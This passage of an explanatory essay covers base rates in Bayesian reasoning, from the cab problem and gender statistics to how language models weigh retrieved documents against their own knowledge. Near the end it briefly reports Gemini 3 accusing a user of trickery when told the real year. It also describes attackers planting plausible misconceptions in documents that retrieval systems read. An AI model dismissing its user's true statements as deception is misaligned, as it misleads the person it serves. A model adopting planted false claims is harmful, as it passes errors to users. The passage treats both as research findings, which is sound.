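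Scholars also dispute what "right 80% of the time" means. Levin, in *A Misuse of Bayes's Theorem*, argues that in ordinary speech it means 80% of the witness's statements are true. On that reading, the answer is 80% by stipulation, and applying the base rate would count the base rate twice, as in Price's newspaper example. Stein, in *A Liberal Challenge to Behavioral Economics*, likewise asks whether the court had already taken the mix of cabs into account.

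If 80% of the cabs the witness called Blue had been Blue, 80% would be the right answer. But Tversky and Kahneman wrote that the witness correctly identified each colour 80% of the time, which describes how the witness responds to cabs of a known colour. Levin's reading also cannot hold for both colours in this city. If 20% of the cabs the witness called Green were Blue, and 80% of those the witness called Blue were Blue, then at least 20% of all the cabs would be Blue, but only 15% are.

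Sherry (2005), in *Bayes's Theorem and Reliability*, replies to Levin that a court can test only how the witness responds to known cabs, but a jury needs to know how far to trust one report about an unknown cab. He also shows why a single accuracy figure is not enough. A witness who recognises 50% of Blue cabs and 85% of Green cabs would be right about 80% of the time in the city, but only 67.5% of the time in a test with equal numbers of each. This witness's reports of "Blue" in the city would be correct only 37% of the time.

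### Objections that only explain the behaviour

Cohen also argued that people may reasonably ignore the mix of cabs because it doesn't affect the witness's eyesight. It doesn't, but it does determine how many Green cabs there are to mistake for Blue ones, and so what share of "Blue" reports are false. The base rate is therefore relevant, though Cohen's argument explains why it seems irrelevant.

Cohen also suggests, and Stein agrees, that jurors judge how complete the evidence about this particular cab is, not the odds. Cohen called this Baconian probability. Completeness does matter, because a court with one witness and a fleet statistic should probably look for paint or a repair record before it decides. But incomplete evidence is a reason to seek more, and it doesn't make the cab any more likely to be Blue.

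In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage argued that people reason badly with probabilities because they evolved to learn from counts of events. When they presented problems as natural frequencies (counts of cases, as in the example of 1,000 accidents) instead of probabilities, the share of answers that people reached by a Bayesian method rose from 16% to 46%. The correct answer is the same in both formats, so the finding is about how to present a base rate, not whether to use it.

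Gigerenzer makes a stronger claim in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, that most such "errors" do not violate probability theory. He argues this partly by distinguishing frequencies from single events. On a strict frequentist view, probability is a property of long series of events, so the chance that this one cab was Blue is undefined and nobody can get it wrong. But a court still has to decide who pays, and a model still has to answer. Over many similar cases, anyone who believes every such witness will be wrong more often than right.

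How people learn the base rate also matters. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, asked participants to read descriptions of people from a group of engineers and lawyers and judge each person's profession. Their judgements came closer to Bayes' rule when they drew the descriptions at random themselves, which showed them that the stated mix applied to the description in front of them.

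In *The base rate fallacy reconsidered* (1996), Koehler reviewed this research and concluded that psychologists had overstated the fallacy. He found that people almost always use base rates to some extent, and use them more when they have learned them from experience or when the rates are reliable. He also objected to applying Bayes' theorem without checking its assumptions or considering the decision-maker's goals. Eugene Borgida and Cynthia Thomsen, in *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater* (1996), found the critique persuasive but thought it went too far, because laboratory experiments and the Bayesian standard are still useful.

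Koehler's review corrects the claim that people routinely ignore base rates, but 80% is still the wrong answer when the problem's figures apply as stated. His objections to mechanical calculation matter more in practice, because real base rates are often ambiguous, unreliable or unstable.

### The reference class problem

Every case belongs to many groups, and the groups have different base rates. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem. Even two correct statistics may not determine an answer. Bar-Hillel described a school of social sciences where 80% of doctoral students are men and 70% of sociology students are women, then asked for the chance that a doctoral student in sociology is a man. The two figures leave open how many of the sociology doctoral students are men. Her participants' median answer was 55%, halfway between the share of men among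 doctoral students (80%) and among sociology students (30%), but nothing in the problem supports that answer.

A model that counts dogs' legs has the same difficulty. "Photographs of dogs", "photographs whose senders ask for a leg count" and "benchmark images" can all accurately describe the same input. Suppose that a service receives 1,000 leg-count requests. An app that teaches children to count sends 700, all with ordinary photographs. Another 250 come from people who noticed something odd, and 50 of their pictures do show a dog with five legs. Researchers running a benchmark send the remaining 50, half of them altered to show five legs. In all, 75 of the 1,000 pictures (7.5%) show a dog with five legs.

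| Group of pictures | Share with five legs | Probability of five after a weak reading (ratio 19) | Probability of five after a good reading (ratio 950) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dog photographs | 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.9% |
| All leg-count requests | 7.5% | 61% | 98.7% |
| Requests from people who noticed something odd | 20% | 83% | 99.6% |
| Benchmark images | 50% | 95% | 99.9% |

The two likelihood ratios are for a model that misreads 1 in 20 four-legged dogs and a model that misreads 1 in 1,000. In both columns, the base rate for all dog photographs gives the opposite answer from the other three base rates.

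The right rate follows from the system's goal. If a share q of all the cases in actual use with the same request, source and reading of the picture really show five legs, answering "five" is wrong in a share 1 − q of them and answering "four" is wrong in a share q. To make the fewest errors, the system should answer "five" when q is more than one half. Because q depends on the mix of cases that reach the system, a rate from any other population is useful only for estimating that mix.

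When nobody has measured that mix, a developer can start from a broader rate and correct it for how cases reach the system:

P(A | reached) / P(B | reached) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(reached | A) / P(reached | B)]

The user asking whether something was wrong with a dog's legs changed the odds in the same way. If every picture is equally likely to prompt a request, the broader rate needs no correction.

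A system should use the base rate for the cases it will receive, narrowed by all available information about how the current case reached it. In the example, a system that can identify which app sent the picture should use 20% for people who noticed something odd and almost zero for the children's app. Otherwise, it should use 7.5%. The error rates should come from the same group as the base rate.

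Which base rate to use depends on how the case was selected, as one of Tversky and Kahneman's own examples shows. In an experiment by Icek Ajzen, some participants learned that 75% of the students who took an exam had passed. Others learned that a psychologist had deliberately chosen a sample in which 75% had passed. The rate for the whole class had a much larger effect on participants' estimates of a particular student's chance of having passed. Tversky and Kahneman thought the two rates should have had roughly comparable effects. That is true only if the student came from the psychologist's sample, because the pass rate in a hand-picked sample is almost useless for judging a student from the class at large.

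A narrower group is usually better, but it provides fewer cases for estimating the rate. Bar-Hillel says that the rate of Blue cabs in the part of town where the accident happened may replace the citywide rate if it is known, but that the citywide rate still counts if the local one is only an estimate. Suppose that Blue cabs had 10 of the 20 recorded accidents in the district, and that the court gives the city's 15% as much weight as 40 accidents. The combined rate is (10 + 6) / (20 + 40), or 27%, and the witness's report raises it to 59%. With 2,000 local accidents, half of them involving Blue cabs, the city's rate would hardly matter, and the probability after the witness's report would be about 80%.

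A model's own prior is only a starting point, because people write about unusual things more often than ordinary ones. A developer can state a better rate in the prompt, but a given model may not use it properly, so this needs measuring. The rate can also change after release, for example if users discover that a model always answers "four" when asked how many legs a dog has, and some start sending it pictures of five-legged dogs for fun.

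### Gender base rates and the people who cite them

Base rates about people raise the same questions as other base rates, and some moral ones. In *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others* (2019), Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji told participants that a man and a woman work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and asked them to estimate the chance that the man was the doctor. Participants then learned which of the two had performed surgery, and estimated again. Their second estimates were close to what Bayes' rule gives from their own figures.

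Cao and colleagues also told participants about "Person X", who learns that a man and a woman have both performed surgery and says the man is more likely to be a doctor. Participants rated this statement unfair, unjust, inaccurate and unintelligent, and many called Person X sexist. In one experiment, the same people first made their own estimates about a pilot and a flight attendant, then condemned Person X for a similar judgement about a doctor.

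In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) repeated these experiments with two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At first, GPT-4o gave the man a median 73% chance of being the doctor, and Claude gave him 67%. Both models also judged Person X more harshly than people did, with median ratings of 2 from GPT-4o, 1 from Claude and 3 to 4 from people on a scale from 1 to 7. In a version with imaginary money, Claude gave nothing to a Person X who favoured the man and 15 cents to one who thought the two equally likely. GPT-4o gave about 15 cents to each.

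The models' initial estimates were actually low. About 87% of American nurses are women. If 40% of doctors are women as well, and the man and woman are otherwise typical, the odds that he is the doctor are

(0.60 × 0.87) / (0.40 × 0.13) ≈ 10

which is a probability of about 91%. By this standard the models used the gender base rates, but gave them too little weight.

The charge of hypocrisy is weaker for the models than for people. Suppose someone starts with a 70% chance that the man is the doctor and thinks doctors are eight times as likely as nurses to perform surgery. If the man performed surgery, he is 95% likely to be the doctor; if the woman did, she is 77% likely to be. On these estimates, gender still matters after the surgery, as Person X assumes. But in 99 to 100% of trials, the models estimated that nurses never perform surgery. On that assumption, anyone who has performed surgery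 is certainly the doctor, man or woman, and Person X's statement is false.

The models were still not fully consistent. They should have been certain after learning who performed the surgery, but often they weren't. Claude gave a probability of 100% in all 210 trials when it first had to estimate how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, but its median probability was 95% when that question came last. Asking a model to state the strength of the evidence before it answers may help it use that evidence, at least in simple cases like this.

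The experiments also mix factual and moral criticism. Fairness, unlike accuracy, doesn't depend only on the numbers, so someone could consistently believe that a statement about a group is accurate but that applying it to a colleague is unfair. The models rated Person X low on both accuracy and fairness, including when Person X talked about butchers, firefighters and construction workers. People condemned such statements less, and their disapproval was not statistically significant for construction workers.

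### Whether accurate statistics can wrong individuals

Philosophers often discuss a 1995 incident involving the historian John Hope Franklin. He was hosting a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington, the evening before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom, when a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to bring her coat. Franklin was black, and in philosophers' versions of the story, most of the club's attendants are black and very few of its members are. Her guess that he was an attendant might then seem statistically reasonable.

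Tamar Gendler uses the case in *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011) to argue that people in a society where race predicts jobs are at an epistemic disadvantage whether they ignore the statistics or learn them. If they ignore the statistics, they give up accurate information, but learning them also creates automatic associations that distort perception and memory or take effort to suppress.

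One reply is that the woman reasoned badly. Franklin recalled telling her that all the club's attendants wore uniforms, and he was not wearing one. Suppose that nine in ten black men at the club were attendants, and that one attendant in 100 was out of uniform. The odds that a black man without a uniform was an attendant would be 0.09 to 1 (9 × 1/100), a probability of about 8%. She let a prior override plain evidence. This supports Gendler's point about distorted perception, but the statistics did not favour the woman's assumption, given the missing uniform.

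Other philosophers think something would be wrong even without such a mistake. Moral encroachment is the view that a belief needs more evidence when the moral stakes are higher. In *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), Sarah Moss defends a version that covers probabilities as well as outright beliefs. She argues that we often have a moral duty to keep in mind that a person may be an exception to the statistics. Someone who takes that possibility seriously doesn't know that Franklin is an attendant, or even that he probably is, so they shouldn't act as if he were.

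Rima Basu argues in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019) that a belief can wrong someone even if the believer never acts on it. One of her examples is the belief, based on a diner's race, that the diner will tip badly. Even if surveys show a real difference in average tips, the diner can still reasonably object to being seen this way.

In *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018), Georgi Gardiner defends the opposing view that only evidence determines what people should believe. She argues that racist beliefs usually already fail that standard, since the people who hold them overrate weak evidence and overlook better evidence. On this view, moral considerations affect how people should act, how carefully they should investigate and what they should pay attention to, but not how probable anything is.

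Decision theory can account for much of the disagreement without altering the base rate. If treating a guest as an attendant is 19 times as bad as failing to ask an attendant for help, nobody should ask unless they are more than 95% sure the person is an attendant, so a 90% statistic is not enough. This fits the idea that moral stakes raise the evidence required, but it leaves the probability at 90%. Basu would say that this leaves out the wrong done by the belief itself. Her critics can answer that doctors have to form beliefs about individuals from group statistics. Sickle cell disease is much more common among people of African descent, and a doctor who ignored that could miss a diagnosis.

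Jessie Munton's diagnosis is closer to the reference class problem. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), she argues that an accurate statistic about a group can still lead to a flawed belief, because people also make assumptions about where else it applies. For example, someone who knows that most surgeons in Britain are men may wrongly expect most current medical students to be men too, or expect surgeons to remain mostly men even if training and hiring changed.

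Munton's account describes an error that a developer can look for, and it applies to statistics about dogs as much as people. Someone who understands exactly where a statistic applies doesn't make this error, so the account cannot explain why that person might still wrong someone. But it covers many practical failures, such as when a system applies figures for today's workforce to a new group of applicants.

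Relying on base rates about people can also concentrate errors on particular people. If 80% of the women working in a hospital are nurses, a system that calls every woman there a nurse is right 80% of the time, and all its mistakes fall on women with other jobs. A low average error rate can hide this. Group rates may also be self-fulfilling, since an employer who expects little of a group may offer its members less training and then find that they perform worse. Partly for such reasons, many countries restrict the use of race or sex in hiring and lending, even where they have some predictive value. Koehler and Shaviro explain that legal scholars disagree about whether courts should admit base rates as evidence.

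How a system should use a group rate therefore depends on the request. If a user asks how common female surgeons are, it should give the figure. If a photograph or document shows someone's job, it should follow that evidence, which nearly always outweighs a gender base rate. If the user asks which of two strangers is the nurse and gender is the only relevant evidence in the input, the system should say that it cannot tell. The base rate makes one answer more probable, but seldom probable enough to justify a claim about a particular person.

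### Scoring ambiguous and informative cases separately

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, tests the last two situations. Parrish and colleagues introduced it in 2022, with 58,492 questions about characteristics such as age, gender, race and religion. In one, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book a cab on Uber, and the question is who was not comfortable using the phone. The short version doesn't include enough information to tell, so the correct answer is that it can't be determined. A longer version adds a sentence that identifies the person. The answer fits the stereotype about older people in some longer versions and contradicts the stereotype in others.

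The separate scores show different faults that an average would hide. The figures below are for four simple policies. Half the questions are ambiguous, and the rest are split equally between those whose answers fit the stereotype and those whose answers contradict it.

| Policy | Ambiguous | Informative, fits stereotype | Informative, contradicts stereotype | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says it cannot tell | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
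| Always follows the stereotype | 0% | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Follows the text if it can, otherwise the stereotype | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Follows the text if it can, otherwise says it cannot tell | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A policy that ignores good evidence has the same 50% average as one that uses it perfectly but guesses from stereotypes when there is none. Comparing the two informative columns shows whether a stereotype weakens a model's use of clear evidence. Parrish and colleagues found that, even with clear evidence, the models they tested were up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate when the right answer fitted the stereotype. On questions about gender, the gap was more than five points for most models.

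*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models on BBQ. On the ambiguous questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 90.6%, Llama-3.3-70B 89.6% and Qwen2.5-72B 83.3%. The models showed almost no stereotyping, but they often refused to answer instead of saying that the text did not settle the question. High scores on ambiguous questions are therefore weak evidence of good judgement unless the same model also answers the informative ones.

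BBQ does not test whether a model knows the true base rates, and many of its stereotypes are inaccurate. It also marks any guess on an ambiguous question as wrong, which suits questions about who did something but would not suit a request for a probability. Even so, it covers more of the problem than a test that uses only altered pictures of dogs. That test covers only the column where clear evidence contradicts the expectation, and a model could do well on it by accepting every unusual reading, regardless of picture quality.

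## Deciding between a model's own knowledge and the documents it is given

BBQ's informative texts are true by stipulation, so a model should always follow them, but documents from the web may be false. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's context to help it answer. Developers use RAG to supply facts that are private or newer than the training data, and to reduce invented answers. The documents may contradict the model's parametric knowledge (what it learned in training).

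In May 2024, Google's search engine advised people to add glue to pizza sauce and to eat a rock a day. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) traces this advice to a joke on a forum and a satirical article. The system followed its documents faithfully, but the model's own knowledge would have been a better guide.

### Keeping a wrong answer or adopting one

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured two opposite errors. Prior bias is keeping a wrong answer when the document is right, and context bias is adopting a wrong answer from the document when the model's own answer was right. The study asked six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and sports records, and altered the answers in the documents by varying amounts. GPT-4o switched to the document's answer 61% of the time when only its own answer was right, and kept its own answer 4% of the time when only the document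 was right. For Claude Opus, the most accurate of the six, the rates were 31% and 4%.

The models were less likely to adopt a document's answer when it was far from their own, or when they were confident in their own. For example, without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, although the reference answer was 30 mg. It accepted 30 mg from the original document and 45 mg from an altered one, but went back to 20 mg when the document contained 300 mg. This is sensible, because a tenfold error in a document is more likely than a true dose so far from the usual range.

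Newer models still defer to a single document. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, followed by a question about it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models answered first and then received the sentence as a new source that contradicted their answer, the rates fell to about 85% and 84%. All five models followed the false sentence less often when it concerned a well-known subject, which is reasonable because models have learned more about such subjects.

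The instructions also affect which answer is right. If a user asks for an answer based only on the document, a false document makes a false answer correct, much as "blue" is correct for the picture of the blue strawberry. With that instruction, the models followed the document nearly always. When told to use their own knowledge, they still followed it in 6 to 71% of cases, depending on the model. (Some benchmarks reward following false documents, which is a different skill from finding the truth.)

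Whether a system should follow its documents 99% of the time depends on how often they are right. That policy is good if they are almost always right, but terrible if half are wrong.

### Why a fixed rule's score is a straight line

Pham and Tran make this argument precise. A system scores 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Under these scores, Chow's reject rule is to answer only when the best answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. Their main measure is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

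Let π be the share of contexts that are right, among those that provide an answer. A fixed rule treats a given input in the same way whatever π is. "Follow the document" is a fixed rule, and so is "ignore the document". If the rule has one average score on right contexts and another on wrong ones, its overall score is

score = π × (score on right contexts) + (1 − π) × (score on wrong contexts)

A rule's overall score is linear in π, the share of contexts that are right. If a rule scores +70 on right contexts and −60 on wrong ones, its overall score is 70π − 60(1 − π) = 130π − 60, which is zero when π = 60/130, or about 46%. If fewer than 46% of the contexts are right, the system would do better to abstain on every question and score zero.

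Suppose another rule relies mainly on the model's memory and scores +40 when the context is right and −10 when it is wrong. Its line is 50π − 10, which crosses the document rule's line at π = 62.5%. When 25% of the contexts are right, the memory rule scores +2.5 and the document rule −27.5. When 90% are right, the memory rule scores +35 and the document rule +57.

A developer who knows π can pick the better rule. The best score then follows the flatter line up to 62.5% and the steeper line after that, so its graph is convex, meaning that it bends upwards. Each further rule adds another line, and the best attainable score is the highest line at each value of π.

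That conclusion is nearly a truism, because knowing π can't make the best choice worse. It is useful mainly as a warning that a benchmark's mix of right and wrong contexts can determine which rule ranks first.

The argument also assumes that deployments differ only in how often the context is right. If the wrong documents in one deployment contain clumsy errors and those in another are skilful forgeries, the score on wrong contexts also changes, which moves the line.

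### Why the size of a disagreement does not show which side is wrong

A system can also decide case by case. When the document and the model give different answers, at most one of them is right, and Bayes' rule gives the odds that the document is right rather than the model. Suppose that, in such conflicts, the document is right twice as often as the model. Suppose also that the model gives the same answer every time it is asked without the document, and that such consistency is five times as common when the model is right as when the document is. The odds are then 2 × 1/5 = 0.4, so the model's answer is 2.5 times as probable as the document's.

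The consistency of the model's answers is useful because it concerns only the model's own knowledge, while the size of the disagreement depends on both the model and the document. AdaCAD, a method from 2025, measures this disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the probabilities the model gives to possible next words with and without the document. The divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and about 0.69 when they have nothing in common. The larger the divergence, the more AdaCAD exaggerates the document's effect on the answer.

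Suppose the model gives answer A a probability of 90% and B 10%, and the document reverses these figures. The divergence is about 0.37. It would be the same if the model had started with 90% on B and the document had reversed the figures in favour of A. If A is true, the document is wrong in the first case and right in the second, but AdaCAD gives it the same extra weight in both.

Symmetry alone doesn't quite settle the question, because large disagreements might be more common when the document is right. Pham and Tran checked for this with Llama-3.1-8B. Among questions with a wrong context, the average divergence at the first word of output was 0.345 when the model knew the answer and 0.343 when its own answer was wrong. This fits their argument, but a more direct test would compare conflicts in which the model is right with conflicts in which the document is right.

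### How fixed rules did on GRACE

Pham and Tran's benchmark, GRACE, keeps the question the same and changes only the context. Each context is a set of facts from Wikidata, an open database, such as who supervised a scientist's doctorate. Every question comes with four versions:

- the original facts, which contain the answer;
- the same facts with one step on the path to the answer missing;
- facts in which a wrong answer replaces the right one;
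- both the right answer and the wrong one.

The researchers also asked each question without context to find out what the model already knew. The model's own answer to a question is the same in all four versions, so any change in its score comes from the context.

Existing methods were tested with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Llama-3.1-8B on 675 questions, or 2,700 question–context pairs. None did well on both right and wrong contexts. The table gives some of their scores and, for a mixture of right and wrong contexts, the share of right ones at which each method would break even. A plain reader is a model that is given only the question and the context and is allowed to use its own knowledge. Astute RAG relies more on the model's memory.

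| Model and method | Right contexts | Wrong contexts | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, plain reader | 70.5 | −63.9 | 48% |
| Qwen, Astute RAG | 40.1 | −8.4 | 17% |
| Qwen, Pham and Tran's system | 64.3 | 17.9 | always positive |
| Llama, plain reader | 55.7 | −19.1 | 26% |
| Llama, AdaCAD | 66.8 | −61.5 | 48% |
| Llama, Pham and Tran's system | 57.6 | −4.1 | 7% |

AdaCAD scored highest of all the methods when Llama's context was right. Its weakness is clearest on the 267 questions where the context was wrong but Llama could answer correctly without it. AdaCAD gave wrong answers to 69.7% of these questions, compared with 19.9% for the plain reader. Both were correct about 12% of the time. The plain reader mostly abstained, and AdaCAD turned many of those abstentions into errors without recovering any of Llama's own knowledge.

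AdaCAD may still suit some systems, since on these figures it beats Llama's plain reader when more than about 79% of the contexts are correct. A developer with a carefully maintained collection of documents might reasonably accept the risk, but one whose system searches the open web probably shouldn't.

### A system with an adjustable prior

Pham and Tran's own system estimates how reliable the model's knowledge is and lets the user set π. It works in four steps:

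1. The model writes short notes on what it knows about the question and the retrieved facts. It does this six times, because facts it knows tend to recur and guesses tend not to.
2. A small trained network estimates the probability that each note is true and attaches a phrase such as "I am confident" or "I believe".
3. The model reads the context and the notes, then reports separately what each supports and whether they conflict.
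4. A trained selector estimates the probability of each candidate answer, adjusts those taken from the context for π, and answers only if the best one exceeds 50%.

The adjustment applies Bayes' rule with a new prior. Pham and Tran trained the selector on data in which 25% of the contexts were right. Suppose it gives a document's answer a probability of 40%, or odds of 2 to 3, in a deployment where 75% of contexts are right. The odds that a context is right are 1/3 in training and 3 in deployment, so the answer's odds are multiplied by nine, to 6 to 1, which is a probability of 86%. If only 10% of contexts in deployment were right, the answer's probability would be 18%.

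With Qwen, the system scored 45.3 across the four kinds of context, and the best existing method scored 29.4. With Llama, the scores were 35.0 and 27.5. Most of the gain came from the notes. When the context was wrong but Qwen could answer the question alone, the plain reader was correct only 8% of the time, and the notes raised this to 67%. Without the notes, Qwen's overall score fell to 23.6, about the same as the plain reader's.

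They also mixed right and wrong contexts in different proportions and told the system the true proportion each time. The figures below are the system's lead, in points, over the best existing method at each proportion.

| Share of right contexts | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead with Qwen | 25.7 | 25.8 | 21.3 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Lead with Llama | 10.7 | 11.7 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 0.7 |

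The lead nearly disappears when almost every context is right, because following the context is then already the best policy. Llama's leads at 75% and 99% were not statistically significant. These results also come from data used to develop the system, so they probably overstate its performance somewhat.

The system did less well on other data. On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contained an altered answer, it roughly tied with Astute RAG when using Qwen. With Llama, it scored −29.1, worse than a method that ignored the documents, which scored −9.5 and abstained on 62% of the questions. The selector was trained on database facts and was badly calibrated on ordinary prose, giving an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time.

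The system did worse still on Housing Statute QA, a set of yes/no questions about housing law, where it scored 2.0 against 11.4 for the plain reader. Weighing the two sources helps only when the model has useful knowledge to add, and Qwen's own knowledge was wrong on 60% of these questions. Setting π to 99% raised the system's score to 8.8.

In practice a developer also has to estimate π. If they check 200 retrieved documents and find that 150 are right, the estimate is 75%, give or take about 6 points. But a single figure for all documents is crude, just as a citywide base rate is crude when better local data exist. A document's source and how it reached the system often provide a better estimate.

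### Copies of one source

Agreement among documents is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. Suppose three reports support the same answer to a yes/no question, and each report is right 65% of the time. Each has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. Starting from even odds, three independent reports give a combined ratio of 1.86³ ≈ 6.4 and an 86% probability that the answer is right. If two of them are copies of the third, the combined ratio is still 1.86 and the probability is 65%.

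Many cases lie between these extremes, such as three reporters who attended the same briefing. For measurements with normally distributed errors, k reports whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent reports. With a correlation of 0.3, three reports are worth about 1.9, and no number of further reports could be worth more than 3.3.

In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested whether models allow for dependence between reports. Their prompts contained six reports, three from each of two sources, and stated how reliable the reports were and the exact degree of dependence. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave probabilities very close to the correct ones. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, counted three copies as about 2.9 independent reports.

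Telling Haiku to count each source once helped when the reports were copies. But when reports with the same source label had independent errors, the instruction made Haiku, Opus and Sol less accurate, because the models discarded useful evidence.

Real documents seldom come with information about how much they depend on one another. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet, usually because of news agencies, shared owners or syndication. They then showed several older models false claims about invented people. Phi4, a small Microsoft model, accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets.

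Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, accepted 64% of the claims after one report and 76% after three copies, a difference that was not statistically significant. When a note explained that the three were reprints of one wire story, the model accepted none. This was an overcorrection, since three reprints should count about as much as one report. When the model could also answer "unsure", it did so every time the note was present.

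Another option is to remove the copies before the model reads them. In a test with real articles, keeping one report from each group of copies cut phi4's acceptance of copied false claims from roughly 60% to 9%. Its acceptance of true ones fell by only 2.4 percentage points. But the program that compared wording missed all 200 articles that a language model had rewritten, so the researchers needed a second method that checks whether a report mentions any new names.

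No method that only reads the reports can always tell whether they are independent. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) proves that identical sets of reports can come from copying or from independent work, and that the two cases can require different conclusions. Bara also had AI agents write reports on the same evidence and combined them as if they were independent. The intervals contained the true value 94% of the time with one report but only 26% with 32. A system should therefore record where each document came from when it retrieves it. A document's own claim about its origin is a poor substitute. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adjust their weighting to a claimed origin even when nothing confirms it.

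### Evidence chosen by someone with an aim

A persuasive argument can be almost worthless as evidence. Suppose a lobbyist could produce an equally convincing case 95% of the time if a policy works and 90% of the time if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so the argument should raise someone's confidence that the policy works from 50% to only about 51%. The argument's quality depends on the lobbyist's skill and motivation, which are the same whether or not the policy works. Language models can write a fluent case for almost anything, so good writing is now even weaker evidence than before.

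Accurate facts can mislead in the same way if an advocate has selected them. Suppose that half of all studies of an effective drug have a favourable result, and one in ten studies of a useless drug do. If three studies chosen at random were all favourable, the likelihood ratio would be 5³ = 125. But if the manufacturer has run 20 studies and shows three favourable ones whenever it has at least three, it could almost certainly show them for an effective drug and would have a 32% chance of doing so for a useless one, so the ratio is only about 3. With 50 studies, the chance for a useless drug rises to 89% and the ratio falls to 1.1.

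| How the reader came to see three favourable studies | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 125 |
| Manufacturer's choice from 20 | 3.1 |
| Manufacturer's choice from 50 | 1.1 |

*Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) describes a reader who makes this mistake as processing the displayed evidence carefully without considering how advocates selected it. A fully Bayesian reader would also consider what an advocate with better evidence would have shown. In a legal example from *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), a simulated prosecutor has location data that support the defendant's alibi, but stresses the ambiguous evidence instead and suggests that the defendant could have slipped away from a party.

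Psychologists use the term "vigilance" for taking a speaker's motives into account. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) links it to how far someone's trustworthiness and incentives justify changing one's mind. People do this to some extent. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which people found scientific work less credible after learning it was privately funded.

But discounting everything interested parties say would also be a mistake. If a manufacturer admits that its product has a dangerous fault, the likelihood ratio is very high, because a company would hardly ever admit this if it were false. An advocate's data can also be strong evidence if they are complete and someone else can check them.

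Attackers can also write false documents for a system to find. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that models adopt an error more often when it matches an answer that is plausible under their priors, so attackers have reason to choose common misconceptions. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding misconceptions to the context, such as the belief that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. The accuracy of an ordinary RAG system fell to 15.0%.

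On a broader set of misleading contexts, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 63.0% with ordinary RAG and 44.7% with no documents, so discarding every suspect document would have made it less accurate. Telling the model to use the context except where it conflicted with established facts raised the score to 73.5%. Chen and colleagues point out that accuracy alone doesn't show why an answer was right. A model may have spotted the false claim or simply ignored the document.

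### Sources with a poor record

A source's past accuracy is often the best available guide to its likelihood ratio. Suppose two sources disagree about a yes/no question, and that one has been right 90% of the time on similar questions and the other 60%. If their errors are independent and the prior odds are even, the odds in favour of the better source's answer are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 6

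or a probability of 86%. If the two sources swapped records, that answer would have a probability of only 14%. The records have to come from similar questions, because a newspaper that reports football scores perfectly may be careless about medicine.

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested this swap on 13 language models, keeping everything else in the scenario the same. When asked directly, most of the stronger models identified the more reliable source almost perfectly. But swapping the records changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 100 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.7's by 33, GPT-5.4's by 6 and Qwen3.8-27B's by none.

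These scenarios have no single right answer, so a smaller change isn't always an error, but no change at all is hard to defend when only the record differs. Poor comprehension can't explain it, because Qwen3.8-27B recognised the better record 99.5% of the time. Explicit instructions on how to weigh evidence made two other Qwen models 39 and 47 percentage points more responsive. A developer who supplies reliability figures should therefore check that they change the model's answers.

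### Chatbots that reject true news

A system that gives too little weight to documents will reject true ones. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release and could not persuade it that the year was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training data ran only through 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. The model accused Karpathy of trickery, then accepted the date and apologised once it could search.

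The model's prior was wrong even before Karpathy offered any evidence. Developers usually release a model months after its training data end, and people then use it for a year or more, so a conversation with a user is unlikely to take place in the year the data end. For public users of Gemini 3 this was impossible, since Google released the model on 18 November 2025, as Storyboard18 reported in *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). The dates on which people use a model are a better reference class than the dates of its training documents.

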